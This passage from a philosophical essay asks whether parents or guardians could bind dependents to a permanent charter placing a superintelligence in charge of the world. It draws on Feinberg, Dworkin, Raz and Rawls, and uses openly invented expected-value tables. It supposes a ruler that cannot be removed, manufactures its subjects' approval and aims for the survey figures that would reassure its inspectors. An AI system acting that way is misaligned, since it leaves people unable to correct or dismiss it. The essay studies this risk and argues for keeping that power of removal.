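One objection to the extension is that selecting an embryo takes nothing away from anyone. *There is a difference between selecting a deaf embryo and deafening a hearing child* argues that a person can consistently accept the first and condemn the second. A common reason is that a different embryo would have become a different child, so the deaf child never had a hearing life to lose. Similar reasoning may apply to people conceived long after the charter, whose parents might never have met without it. It does not apply to Leila, who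 already exists and is due to get a vote.

The charter's supporters can promise that Leila will be healthy and content, and they may be right, but to answer Davis's revised question they would also have to say what she will be able to decide.

### Every upbringing closes options

An objection associated with Claudia Mills, the best-known critic of Feinberg's principle, is that every upbringing closes options, so no parent can keep a child's future open (*The child's right to an open future?*, 2003). Millum gives two examples. Shamina takes a good job in another city, where her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer foreign language. Graeme declines to have his baby daughter baptized into a sect that only admits people baptized as infants, so she can never join it. Both parents have permanently closed an option that an adult has a right to choose, but hardly anyone would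 say that either has violated a child's rights.

Requiring parents to provide every option would be even less realistic than forbidding them to remove any. Adults may publish newspapers and broadcast their opinions on television. If Leila had a claim to be able to do both at eighteen, her parents would have to buy her a newspaper and a television channel.

More options are not always better, either. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, takes Feinberg to mean that an option is open to a child only if she can take it seriously as a possible life for herself. But responsible parents deliberately close some options in this sense. A well-brought-up woman cannot seriously consider making her living by defrauding pensioners, and she is no worse off for it. Millum adds that parents would be neglecting their daughter if they left her to form her own moral character so as not to influence her.

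These objections defeat the claim to as many options as possible, but most philosophers who cite Feinberg mean something more modest. Lotz (2006), in *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future*, asks parents to help provide a range of feasible and valuable options and the skills to think critically about them. Shamina and Graeme can both do that.

The ruler might also leave a child a reasonable range of options, which is a problem for the charter's opponents. Leila could have thousands of careers, faiths and cities to choose from, and a supporter could call that a reasonable range with one option missing. Millum objects to the modest version because Feinberg gave no way to tell which options a child must have. An opponent of the charter therefore needs a separate reason to think the missing option matters more than music lessons.

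### A claim to self-government

One reply is to interpret the claim as requiring much less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* describes an open future as one in which children become adults capable of choosing their own conception of the good. Millum calls a similar reading the weak interpretation. It protects only the development of a child's capacities, and he thinks few philosophers would dispute it.

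Read literally, though, the weak claim might permit the charter. Leila could grow into a thoughtful, independent woman who has a well-argued opinion of the ruler but no means of acting on it. To rule out that outcome, the claim has to cover a few basic powers as well as the capacity to use them. She needs the power to speak and organize, to run her own life, and to take part in changing whoever governs her.

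These powers deserve special protection because people use them to get other options back. When a school drops its music lessons, parents can campaign to restore them. If the ruler closed a profession to women, or a city to the old, Leila would need some way of reopening it. Losing one option is usually bearable when many others remain, but the charter would remove her means of defending the others.

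Millum would say that this argument no longer draws on Feinberg's, and he also doubts Feinberg's derivation. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides when she is able to decide. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, she may take it, even though he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A six-year-old does not have this autonomy yet, so it is hard to see how anyone could fail to respect it now. *No right to an open future* (Millum 2025) concludes that there is no distinct right to an open future, and that whatever is sound in the idea comes from the child's interests or from other, undisputed rights.

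He may well be right, but the charter's opponents can accept this with little damage to their case. The ruler would still be governing Leila when she is thirty and has every capacity that an adult needs. Each time it refused her a vote, it would be overriding a decision she was making then. Similarly, a man who sets a trap in January wrongs the hiker it injures in June, even if she had no plans to visit when he set it. We can see what he did wrong without a theory of rights held in trust.

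### What protects Bridget?

Bridget will never choose a government, so an argument based on a person's future vote does not apply to her. A careless reformer might conclude that permanence is harmless in her case and offer two charters, one with a right of repeal for people who will one day have capacity, and one without it for people who never will.

Feinberg's other classes of rights give her some protection. She has the right not to be harmed, which everyone shares, and dependency rights, which Feinberg assigned mainly to children but which adults can hold in unusual circumstances. Neither depends on what she will be able to do later. Millum similarly argues that cutting off the baby's legs would be wrong even if nobody ever expected the child to walk.

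Some of her options are also worth keeping open for the more ordinary reason that her preferences may change. She might come to love swimming at fifty, or tire of a housemate she now likes. Her brother can notice such changes and act on them if he is allowed to move her.

Under the reformer's second charter, Bridget would have all these rights, but nobody could enforce them against the ruler. Virginia's officials also acknowledged duties towards Carrie Buck. The case for repeal may be stronger for Bridget than for a woman who could at least protest, because only other people could remove a ruler that neglected Bridget. That case rests on her present need for protection rather than on a future self. Giving Bridget the same charter as Leila would also be safer, because voters are more likely to notice and repair a bad government when they live under it themselves.

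### What a right of repeal is worth

None of this shows that a right of repeal is worth having no matter what people give up for it. An invented calculation helps show how much it might be worth. Life without any charter scores 0. A permanent charter scores 100 under a good ruler and –1000 under a bad one. A revocable charter scores 90 under a good ruler, because elections take resources and people hesitate to rely on an arrangement that might end. Under a bad ruler it scores –50, because people suffer for a while and then leave.

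If *p* is the chance of a bad ruler, the expected scores are:

- Permanent: 100(1 – *p*) – 1000*p* = 100 – 1100*p*
- Revocable: 90(1 – *p*) – 50*p* = 90 – 140*p*

Permanence is better only if 10 is greater than 960*p*, so the chance of a bad ruler at any point during its time in power must be below 10/960, or about 1 per cent. Over Leila's eighty years, a ruler that started out good could have no more than about a one-in-8,000 chance of turning bad in any year.

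Evidence for such a low figure would be very hard to get. An engineer who wanted to be 95 per cent confident that a machine fails less than 1 per cent of the time would need about 300 independent trials without a failure. Nobody can run 300 trials of a system governing the world, and the system might behave differently in a simulation.

The 1 per cent threshold holds only if people can recognize and remove a bad ruler. If they can't, the revocable charter also scores –1000. Dismissing a good ruler might also end in disaster if a deadly rival replaced it, and that scores –1000 too.

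| Assumption about the revocable charter | Permanence scores higher if the chance of a bad ruler is below |
|---|---|
| People always remove a bad ruler | 1.0% |
| Removal works half the time | 2.1% |
| People notice half of all bad rulers and can remove half of those | 4.0% |
| Removal works one time in ten | 9.5% |
| Removal never works | 100% |
| Removal always works, but a good ruler has a 5% chance of dismissal followed by disaster | 6.4% |
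| The same, with a 10% chance | 11.1% |

When removal never works, the permanent charter outscores the revocable one, but its own score is no better than before. The revocable charter's score has fallen because people bear the burden of elections that cannot protect them. With a 10 per cent chance of a bad ruler, the permanent charter scores –10 and the revocable one –19, so a sensible proxy would refuse both. The permanent charter scores below zero whenever that chance exceeds about 9 per cent, regardless of the revocable one's score. Doubts about whether people could ever remove a superintelligence are therefore mainly a reason not to install one.

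Voters could also make a revocable charter permanent later, an advantage these figures leave out. Suppose a trial reliably shows whether a ruler is good or bad, and voters then choose permanence, raising the revocable charter's score under a good ruler from 90 to 98. In that case, immediate permanence would be worth choosing only if the chance of a bad ruler were below about 0.2 per cent. Parents of later six-year-olds would face the same question with better evidence.

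The scores also vary from person to person. Harold may have only three years left, so the harm to him from a permanent bad ruler might be 100 instead of 1000. If the other scores stay the same, his threshold is about 17 per cent. Considering only his own prospects, he could reasonably accept a risk that would be reckless for Leila, although he refused it in his signed statement.

### How permanence could keep options open

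Defenders of the charter make their best argument by accepting everything Feinberg wanted for children. Death ends a child's options, and poverty and illness leave her with few. If a superintelligence could end epidemics and poverty and add fifty healthy years to Leila's life, it would give her far more options than any government has. In exchange, she would give up one vote among nearly six billion, which would almost certainly never decide anything. And if human voters are the most likely cause of a catastrophe, letting them dismiss the superintelligence would put all her other options at risk.

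People already accept some permanent steps for this reason. Vaccination can't be undone and babies don't consent to it, but Feldman argues that anyone who believes in a right to an open future should want children to have more access to vaccines, even when their parents object. Most vaccines also protect a whole population only if 85 to 95 per cent of people receive them. A supporter could say that protection from dangerous AI is similar, since it fails if even one large country withdraws.

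Schmidt (2023) argues in *The freedom of future people* that liberals who value freedom have reason to care about the freedom of people in the distant future. Extinction would end that freedom. But a bad ruler that nobody could remove for a million years would deprive more people of their freedom than every past tyranny combined, so concern for future people makes both mistakes worse.

If a proxy knew that every revocable arrangement would end in extinction and that a permanent ruler would be good, concern for Leila's options would favour permanence. Her claim to an open future therefore does not rule out every permanent commitment. It requires anyone who wants to remove her power to change her government to show that keeping that power would harm her more than losing it. At present, nobody can estimate the chance of a bad ruler or the danger of repeal well enough to show this.

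Comparing one vote with fifty years of health is also misleading. Leila's vote alone would matter little, but six billion people's votes together would give them some power over the ruler, and the charter would remove all those votes at once. The extra years would then last only as long as the ruler kept providing them. Vaccination programmes do not require people to give up such power. A child may keep her immunity for life, but if a vaccine turns out to be harmful, legislators can withdraw it before younger children receive it.

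## Would the dependent's later approval justify the commitment?

Leila's father might admit that he is giving up something of hers and still expect her to thank him for it when she is thirty. Parents often reason this way about vegetables, bedtimes and piano practice. If the same reasoning works for the charter, Leila's approval at thirty would count as consent given late.

Hobbes had a version of this idea in chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, where he calls the person who acts in another's name the actor and the person who owns the action the author. A guardian may act for a child or for someone who has lost his reason, but the dependent becomes the author of those acts only if he gains the use of reason and then judges them reasonable. Until then, the guardian's authority comes from whoever governs the dependent, so Hobbes thought such guardians could exist only under a government. On this account,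 the state could let Leila's father vote in her name, but the vote would be hers only if she grew up and judged it reasonable. Hobbes offers her no way to undo the vote if she judges it unreasonable.

### The parent's wager

The modern debate began with *Paternalism* (1972) by Gerald Dworkin (not Ronald Dworkin, who wrote about Margo). Gerald Dworkin described a parent's interference as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of it. He emphasized "future-oriented consent", meaning what the child will come to welcome, and he intended it as a limit on parents. A father may drag his son away from a busy road because the boy will one day agree with him, but he can't justify a rule that exists only for his own convenience in this way.

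Other parts of the essay help the charter's supporters less. Dworkin thought that sensible adults would accept some protection from their own worst decisions, especially those that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, much as they buy insurance. But he imagined them consenting to an elected government with carefully defined limits, because consent given in advance is close to a blank cheque. He also cites John Stuart Mill, who usually trusted people to judge their own interests but made an exception for someone who tries to "decide irrevocably now" about his distant future. Mill trusted judgments that rest on experience and that people can reverse when experience goes against them. Leila's father has no experience of superintelligent rule, and he would be deciding irrevocably about someone else's future.

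Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, developed the wager into a full theory in which any justified interference rests on the person's actual consent. Van De Veer's reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), reproduces her conditions that the person must explicitly consent beforehand or afterwards, or be disposed to consent afterwards if asked or given a relevant piece of information. Carter had already anticipated abuse in her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), which excludes consent obtained by "warping" the person's preferences and consent that rests on missing information or a logical error.

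Donald Van De Veer objected that people keep a right until they give it up, so he found it "surpassingly mysterious" how later approval could remove a right that someone had already infringed. He imagined hoodlums who knock a man out, keeping him off a plane that later explodes. The man is glad to be alive, but the hoodlums still wronged him.

Chwang (2009) argues in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that being glad of an outcome is not the same as consenting to it. If a prankster throws a woman's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it, she can be glad of the result and still demand payment for her ruined belongings. Chwang thinks that consenting, before or after the event, means not minding, in the sense of giving up one's complaint. When a graduate student cited one of his drafts and asked permission afterwards, Chwang said he didn't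 mind, even though he had no wish to see the draft cited.

This is a good defence of subsequent consent, but it greatly reduces what Leila's consent could achieve. Like the woman with the wet bag, she might be grateful at thirty for the ruler's medicine and still object to her father's vote. If she doesn't mind the vote, she gives up only her own complaint about it, not other people's.

Her approval would also apply only to the past. Mill's example of justified interference was a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, whom a passer-by seizes because there is no time to warn him. The seizure lasts a few seconds, so the man can approve of all of it afterwards. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, his ignorance justifies only a temporary restriction of his freedom. The charter, however, would have no end. At thirty, Leila could approve of twenty-four years of the ruler's government,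 but she might think differently about the next fifty.

Tziporah Kasachkoff, another critic, asked what happens when someone is grateful for an interference and later regrets it. Chwang replies that people also change their minds before an event, so the puzzle affects every kind of consent. That is true, but the puzzle matters less where people can act on their latest opinion. A woman who joins a club at thirty and tires of it at fifty can resign, and nobody has to decide which opinion was the real one. Under the charter, Leila's opinion would have no effect at either age.

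### Approval that is actual, predicted or owed

Leila's father votes while she is six, so he can only predict whether she will approve as an adult. Van De Veer pointed out that lightning might strike someone before she could give the consent that was supposed to justify interfering with her, which would make the morality of the act depend on chance. Chwang answers that evidence about earlier consent can mislead people too, as when someone tricks a surgeon into thinking a patient has agreed. Perhaps a reasonable expectation of consent is enough to excuse the person who acts.

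Such an expectation is very reasonable at the bridge, because hardly anyone wants to fall into a river. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent*, considers a similar case, an unconscious patient who would surely have agreed to life-saving treatment. The doctor can rely on values the patient already has, or at least on values nearly everyone shares. But Leila has no political values yet, and reasonable adults disagree about the charter. Phipps-Morgan (2012), in *Autonomy and Paternalism*, quotes Douglas Husak's warning that a free person may choose what "others could not have reasonably expected". If Leila says no at eighteen, her father's prediction can no longer justify ruling her, though it may have been reasonable when he made it.

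Matthew Clayton proposes a different standard. In *Independence for Children*, he argues that parents owe a young child an upbringing based on ideals and reasons she can accept later, whatever religious or ethical values she goes on to hold. This view, which he had developed in a 2006 book, uses retrospective consent to restrain parents without requiring them to predict what a child will think. Since a father can't know whether his daughter will become a nun or an atheist, he should act on reasons that either could accept. Reading lessons easily meet this standard. But in *Anti-Perfectionist Childrearing*, Clayton (2013) holds that parents act illegitimately if they enrol a child in controversial religious practices.

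Many parents would find this rule much too strict, and the philosopher Christina Cameron has denied that the political principle behind it applies to families. A milder rule would consider how hard it would be for the child to reject the practice later. A woman who leaves her parents' church may have lost some Sunday mornings and upset her mother, but she can leave. The charter would fail even the milder rule, because the dependent could never leave it. Cameron's objection would not help the charter's supporters, because choosing a government is a political matter.

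Supporters could instead appeal to the approval that Leila ought to give. On this view, a reasonable and well-informed woman would endorse the charter, so the adult Leila would be mistaken to reject it. Dworkin saw no gain in describing interference as something that people's fully rational selves want, and he referred readers to Isaiah Berlin on the dangers of doing so. One danger is that nothing Leila says could count against the charter, because supporters would treat her agreement as confirmation and her refusal as a failure to understand. If the charter is so good that everyone ought to approve of it, its supporters should argue for its goodness directly, since their case no longer depends on whether Leila actually approves.

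### How an upbringing can produce approval

Suppose Leila does approve at thirty. The ruler will have governed her schools, newspapers and doctors since she was six, so its rule may have produced the approval that is supposed to justify it. The title of David Archard's article *Self-justifying paternalism* (1993) is a good name for this problem.

Approval can also develop without propaganda. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wishes that shrink to fit what is available without the person noticing. Someone who has never been able to remove a ruler may stop wanting to.

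Leila's father could reply that every value has causes. He learned to admire democracy from his own parents and teachers, and nobody thinks his admiration is fake. Phipps-Morgan explains that Joel Feinberg accepted this point, because a person needs at least a rudimentary character before she can choose to change it. If approval counted only when no one had influenced it, nobody's approval would count. We therefore need a way to distinguish educating someone from manufacturing her approval.

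Carter's theory, as Phipps-Morgan summarizes it, rules out approval that the interference itself has caused, for example through brainwashing. This rule is clear enough for an adult who already had an opinion, because the opinion he held before the brainwashing should count for more. Chwang notes that children are a harder case because they never had an earlier opinion to compare. Cult members teach their children values that will make them grateful for the cult's restrictions, and ordinary parents do something similar with ordinary restrictions. Chwang suggests distinguishing causes that work through a person's reasoning from causes that bypass it, but leaves the details to others.

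The philosopher of education Paul Hirst offered a more practical test. *The Aims of Upbringing, Reasonable Affect, and Parental Rights* reports that he thought indoctrination at least limits how far a person considers what justifies her beliefs. He thought his own upbringing had done this, because nobody had introduced him to questions about justification. An inspector could apply his test to Leila's school by asking whether the teachers present arguments against the charter and let pupils defend those arguments.

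A clever ruler could pass that inspection. It might allow lively debates because it had predicted that they would change very few minds. A further test is whether people would stop approving if the ruler gave them reason to. Children who understand arithmetic can catch their teacher's mistakes. But if a preacher trains his followers to treat each of his failures as a test of their faith, they will go on approving however badly he behaves, and an outsider can learn almost nothing about him from their approval.

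Democracies don't pass this test perfectly either. They teach children to value democracy, and many citizens would probably remain loyal to a rather bad one. But a democratic government doesn't have to rely on that loyalty to show it is good, because voters can dismiss it and compare it with governments in other countries.

### When 95 per cent approve

Manufactured approval is weak evidence that a ruler is good. Suppose that 95 per cent of people who grow up under a good ruler approve of it as adults, and that 90 per cent of people who grow up under a bad one do too, because it is good at winning children over. An inspector starts with even odds, as she did with Bridget's contentment, and asks one adult, who approves. The probability that the ruler is good rises only from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent.

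If the adult disapproves, the probability that the ruler is bad rises from 50 per cent to 0.10 / (0.05 + 0.10), or about 67 per cent. Disapproval is better evidence than approval because it is twice as common under a bad ruler as under a good one. A ruler that reported only how many people were satisfied would leave out what the dissatisfied people said and why, which is the most useful part of the survey.

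| Share who approve under a bad ruler | Chance that the ruler is good after one person approves |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 10% | 90% |

Asking more people would help the inspector only if she knew accurately what figure to expect under each ruler. If she knew that the true figures were exactly 95 and 90 per cent, a random survey of a thousand adults would usually be enough to tell the two rulers apart. But she could know this only from experience of other planets under other superintelligences. If her estimates might be wrong by five points either way, a result of 93 per cent would fit a good ruler or a bad one, however many people she asked. A bad ruler that knew which figure would reassure her could also aim for it.

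### The option of puberty

Islamic marriage law has long given later approval some force. Classical jurists let guardians contract marriages for children, but under the option of puberty (*khiyar al-bulugh*), some of these children could repudiate the marriage when they reached puberty. In the Hanafi school, the option normally applied only if the guardian was someone other than the child's father or paternal grandfather. The jurists trusted those two to act from affection, much as Chief Justice Burger trusted parents in *Parham*.

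The Dissolution of Muslim Marriages Act of 1939, which still applies in India, extended the option to marriages that fathers had arranged. A woman can obtain a court decree ending her marriage if her father or another guardian gave her in marriage before she was fifteen, she repudiated the marriage before she turned eighteen, and the couple had not consummated it.

Child marriage does great harm, and a right to end the marriage later is a poor substitute for forbidding it. But the right shows that later approval carries weight only if refusing would have ended the commitment. If a woman of seventeen knows that she can end the marriage, has somewhere else to live and decides to stay, she has made a decision that her guardian could not make for her. Without that right, her silence would be as hard to interpret as Leila's under the charter.

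The option's faults matter for the charter too. A girl who has never heard of the option can't use it, and one whose family would throw her out may not dare to. The rule about consummation is worse, because it lets a husband take away his wife's right through his own conduct. A right to reject the charter would be just as insecure if the ruler could bring about the conditions that cancelled it.

### What Leila's approval would need

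When an arrangement still has power over the person who approves of it, that approval supports the arrangement only if it meets four conditions. These conditions follow from the ways such approval can go wrong.

The first requirement is that Leila form her views independently. Her father may raise her to support the ruler, as other parents raise their children to be socialists or Catholics, but she must also meet the ruler's opponents, and they must be free to try to persuade her. Under the charter, she could meet them only for as long as the ruler allowed it.

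Leila also needs information, as Carter's theory requires. She would have to know what her father gave up for her and how the ruler had treated people less able to complain than she is, including people like Bridget. Even if the ruler opened all its records, she could not easily compare it with another government, because when she was thirty, none would have existed since she was six.

The third condition is that the dependent has a real alternative, which answers the worry about the fox. Elster suggested that necessity can't have shaped a person's wish to do something if the person is free to do it and free not to. Leila wouldn't meet this condition, because she would have no other government to choose. Finally, her refusal must have an effect, as it does for a woman who can use the option of puberty. A person can leave a marriage without ending anyone else's, but a government of the whole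 planet couldn't release Leila alone. Her refusal could have an effect only if she could join with others to change the government, or if some part of the world lay outside it.

A generous ruler might partly meet the first two conditions, but the charter's terms rule out the other two. At thirty, Leila might sincerely tell her father that he had chosen well, and he would have good reason to be pleased. But her answer could not justify his choice, because the ruler would have stayed whatever she said. She also could not speak for the children who grew up to disapprove.

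These conditions might seem too strict. The two-year-old whose surgeon removed a cancerous eye may say at twenty that her parents were right, and her opinion surely counts for something although she can't have the eye back. Leila couldn't reverse what happened to her either, but the patient's approval is much better evidence than Leila's would be. The surgeon did not bring the patient up, has no power over her now and can't punish a complaint, and she can read about children who did not have the operation. Even so, the tumour is what justified her parents' decision, and it would have done so even if she had grown up to resent them.

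Only a revocable charter could meet all four conditions, and supporters of the charter might object to this. It means they can't rely on later approval to justify a permanent charter, but it doesn't show that a permanent charter must be wrong.

### People who will never be able to approve

Harold could approve later only if someone cured his dementia. Suppose the ruler does, and Harold says he was wrong to oppose it. Because the ruler would have repaired his brain, his daughter would want to know whether it had restored the man who signed the statement or made him more favorable to the ruler. If doctors outside the ruler's control found his memories and other opinions intact, his change of mind would deserve respect. If nobody could check, she should give more weight to what he wrote before the treatment.

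Bridget will never be able to approve of the commitment. Hobbes observed that someone can act in the name of a hospital or a bridge, but neither can authorize those acts, and on his account the same would be true of her. Gerald Dworkin's wager on later approval doesn't fit her case either, because her brother will never find out whether he has won.

A brief period of understanding would not necessarily solve the problem either. Chwang imagines a creature that happily wears a red hat all its life, except for five lucid minutes when it decides the hat is demeaning and orders everyone to keep it off for good. He has no firm view about whether they should obey. If a drug let Bridget understand the charter for an afternoon, it would be just as unclear why her answer should govern the next fifty years, when she would again care about music, food and her brother.

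If everything people do for Bridget needed her later approval, her brother could never take her to the dentist. Carter did not require such approval. According to Phipps-Morgan, Carter justified interfering with people who can't look after themselves on the grounds of their incompetence, because without help their lives would be in danger or grossly unhappy. That is a good reason to treat Bridget's toothache, but it doesn't give whoever treats it the right to rule her for life. The fact that she will never be able to object doesn't by itself give them that right either.

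## Could authority over dependents be justified without consent?

Bridget has always lived under a government she never authorized. Legislators make laws that bind her, and officials decide how much her care may cost. Leila also lives under a state she never chose. A supporter of the charter could therefore accept that no proxy can consent for either of them and still argue that consent is unnecessary. If existing states may rule dependents without it, a superintelligence that governed better could too.

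Legal systems treat a third of humanity as unable to govern their own lives, according to Dwyer's *Clarifying Parens Patriae* (2025). Anyone who thinks all rule without consent is wrong would have to object to the laws that protect these people, including laws against cruelty to children.

Dwyer distinguishes two ways in which a state governs dependents. Some laws, such as a ban on theft, apply to everybody in the same way, including children. Other decisions replace a choice that a capable adult would make for herself, as when a judge orders surgery for a disabled man. Dwyer argues that when making these decisions, the state must act like a private guardian and serve only the dependent's welfare, whatever other people would gain.

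A supporter would compare the charter to the ban on theft. But a world ruler would have to both divide up the world's care budget, weighing Bridget's needs against everyone else's, and decide whether she should move house, where only her needs should count. States give these jobs to different institutions, such as a finance ministry and a court. English monarchs once had an interest in both. According to Dwyer, from at least the thirteenth century they took charge of people without capacity, mainly or only those who owned property, to collect rents. The protective version of the role probably dates from the seventeenth century, when the Court of Chancery took it over.

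### How a decent state differs

The charter's supporters need a precedent that most people accept, so they should compare the charter with reasonably decent states. People can amend the laws of such a state, which matters even to those who could never do it themselves. In 1974, Virginia repealed the 1924 law under which surgeons had sterilized Carrie Buck. The repeal came far too late for Buck, but it protected younger women who had no more political power than she did. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) describes an argument by the political theorist Ludvig Beckman that present governments do not rule over future people, because future people can repeal any law they inherit. They could not repeal the charter, so the people who voted for it would still be ruling Leila when she was fifty.

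Turnover in office also helps dependents by making past failures easier to admit. A new minister can say that care homes were a disgrace under her predecessor because this doesn't reflect badly on her, whereas a ruler that never left office would always be judging its own record.

The freedom to emigrate protects dependents less than it protects anyone else. Leila can leave only if her parents do, and Bridget would need her brother to take her and a country willing to admit her. Australia, for example, can refuse a visa because of what a person's care would probably cost. But a government needs nurses and taxpayers to stay, so their freedom to leave gives it some reason to treat everyone tolerably.

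Existing states also have limited power, because they can't watch everyone and they rely on officials who sometimes refuse cruel orders. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce laws, and thinks their superhuman capacity for enforcement would both strengthen and undermine the rule of law. Such enforcement could help Bridget if the law forbade neglect in care homes, since no home could hide it. But it would also prevent a sympathetic nurse from quietly breaking a law that neglected her.

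Some states have almost none of these safeguards. A girl born in North Korea cannot vote out the Kim family, which has ruled since 1948, and her parents would risk their lives trying to leave with her. The charter might take very little from her and give her enough to eat. Her government is not a precedent for the charter, because hardly anyone outside the country thinks its rule over her is justified. But her proxy would have a much stronger reason to vote yes than Leila's father has, and if the rest of the world refused, she would remain under the Kims' rule.

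### The cost of refusing

If proxies reject the charter, the children who die next year will not have consented to that decision either. Nearly five million children under five die every year, many of them from pneumonia, diarrhoea, malaria or complications of birth, which doctors can often prevent or treat cheaply. These children often die for lack of clean water, a nearby clinic or peace, all of which depend heavily on government, rather than for lack of a medical discovery. This is a difficulty for the view that hospitals could use a superintelligence's discoveries without letting it rule.

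The harm done by a refusal depends on what else the drafters would offer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good permanent ruler would save four million of these children a year, and a good revocable one would save 3.6 million because some officials would hold back until they knew it would last. If the drafters offer both, a proxy who insists on a right of repeal saves 400,000 fewer children a year. If they offer only permanence, refusing means four million more deaths a year until they offer something else. The drafters would deserve much of the blame for withholding the safer version, but a proxy would still have to weigh those deaths, along with the risk of a bad ruler, which could kill far more people than it saved.

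Ross Mittiga argues that a grave enough emergency, such as climate change, can make powers legitimate that normally would not be. A similar argument could be made from deaths on this scale. Barrett and Schmidt reply to Mittiga that many theorists think a state can lose its legitimacy by acting very badly, but few think it can become legitimate just by doing enough good. Even on Mittiga's view, the powers depend on the emergency, so a ruler that ended deaths from diarrhoea within ten years would then need some other basis for governing Leila.

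### The ruler as a fiduciary

Several philosophers have tried to justify authority without relying on each person's consent, and the charter's supporters could use any of their arguments. One approach treats the ruler as a fiduciary, someone who, like a trustee, holds power over another's affairs and must use it only for that person's benefit.

The legal theorist Fox-Decent argues in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011) that the state is a fiduciary of its people, and he starts from its power over them instead of their agreement. In his view, people need a public authority to secure equal freedom, and once it exists they cannot resist it. Whoever holds such power owes the people under it a duty to govern on their behalf and according to law, and the right to make and enforce laws comes from that duty. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009) derive human rights from the same duty and hold that a state owes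 these rights to foreigners under its power as well as to citizens.

The theory draws on Immanuel Kant, who thought that parents owe a child care until she can look after herself because they brought her into the world without her consent. The Prindle Institute explains that, for Kant, parents may control a child without her consent, for instance by spending her money, but may not use her. Kant also held that nobody can validly agree to become a slave, so in his view consent is not always necessary for authority and not always enough to create it.

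In *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory*, Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) propose a test for rulers, which is that a state's actions must always be interpretable as taken on behalf of everyone subject to its power. Bridget counts as much as any voter under this test. It rules out a plan to save money by letting people like her die early, but it can allow a tax for schools she will never attend, because she gains from living among educated people.

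Rost thinks the fiduciary theory cannot justify permanent rule. On his account, people need not choose their ruler, but the ruler must act in their interest and the arrangement must remain revocable. He gives little argument for revocability, and it doesn't obviously follow. Fox-Decent bases the fiduciary duty on power that people cannot resist, and Kant himself denied that subjects may overthrow a bad ruler. A supporter could argue that a superintelligence would still be a fiduciary, even if it were the hardest one to resist.

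A better argument for Rost's condition is that fiduciary duties need someone to enforce them. A court can remove a trustee who steals or a guardian who neglects his ward. If no one can do this, the beneficiary depends on the trustee's goodwill, which is what fiduciary law exists to avoid. In Kant's account, parents also lose their authority when the child grows up, so a ruler on that model would have to release Leila at some point.

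Criddle and Fox-Decent also cite an American case that supports revocability. Mississippi had given a lottery company a twenty-five-year charter, then banned lotteries. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879) because the power to govern is a trust, "no part of which can be granted away". By that reasoning, legislators could hardly sign away all of their successors' power to govern.

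The fiduciary theory has more trouble explaining why anyone must obey. *Special Agents*, a paper on parental authority, points out that a doctor is also a fiduciary, but her patient has no duty to follow her orders. Patients also normally choose their doctors. A superintelligence could therefore owe Leila a duty of care without having the right to command her.

### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's, and defends an answer he calls the service conception. Under this conception, one person has authority over another if the other would probably comply better with reason by following that person's directives than by using her own judgment (Fox-Decent, 2014, *Fiduciary Authority and the Service Conception*). For example, a walker lost in fog does well to obey a mountain guide, even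 one she never hired.

Better judgment alone does not justify authority over a dependent. A stranger who knows more about nutrition than Leila's father does not gain the right to decide what she eats. Raz's theory seems the best one for a superintelligence, especially one that rules dependents, because its judgment would be better than Leila's on almost everything, but the same is true of nearly any adult. Fox-Decent reports a related criticism, that Raz cannot account for the special standing of authorities to impose duties. Fox-Decent tries to repair the theory by adding a fiduciary duty, which brings back the problem of enforcement.

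Raz also limits authority to matters on which acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Acting well matters more when a six-year-old crosses a road, but not when a thirty-year-old woman chooses a husband, even if a machine would choose better. The ruler's authority over Leila should therefore shrink as she grows up. It should also vary from person to person, since a pharmacologist has less reason than other people to defer to a government about drugs. A charter that gives one ruler permanent power over everyone, on every subject, goes far beyond what Raz's theory could support.

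Many people also think they should obey a law because they had a fair part in making it, even if an expert could have written a better one. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the service conception cannot convincingly account for democratic authority. If he is right, a ruler could pass Raz's test and still lack something that Leila's elected government will have when she is grown.

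Under Raz's theory, people don't have to understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to check its record. Rost thinks a superintelligent ruler would make this difficult because it would change the world so much that nobody could easily tell how things would have gone without it, and because it could anticipate and influence the figures people used to judge it. Leila's parents can check a school's record for her, but they would struggle to check the ruler's. If the ruler's judgment deteriorated in its fortieth year, it would lose its authority under Raz's theory but keep its power.

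### Choosing without knowing who one will be

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they did not know who they were going to be. Because they might be children, or might lose their reason through illness or injury, they would authorize others to act for them in those conditions. Rawls thought that a guardian should follow the dependent's settled preferences if the guardian knows them, and otherwise secure the things that anyone would want whatever their plans, such as liberties, opportunities and income. He thought the guardian must also be able to argue that the dependent would accept the decision on gaining or recovering their reason.

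This favours following the signed statement in Harold's case and protecting basic liberties in Leila's. Those liberties include the right to vote, and Rawls gave them priority over income.

Rawls's imaginary choosers decide only once, so he thought they must not agree to anything they could not live with if it turned out badly. Someone who might turn out to be Bridget, under a ruler that neglected her, would refuse to sign the charter. Its supporters can answer that the same person might turn out to be a child who dies of malaria because everyone refused. Both outcomes are terrible, so considering the worst case does not clearly favour signing or refusing. It does favour a revocable charter, if people could use the ruler to fight malaria while keeping the power to dismiss it.

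This theory is hard to apply to Bridget. Rawls mostly had in mind citizens who cooperate throughout their lives, and Martha Nussbaum criticized him for leaving severe disability for later. More income may mean nothing to Bridget. But the choosers could ask what they would want if they turned out to be like her, and they would probably want kind, familiar carers and somebody to notice if those carers stopped being kind.

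### A trustee who can object

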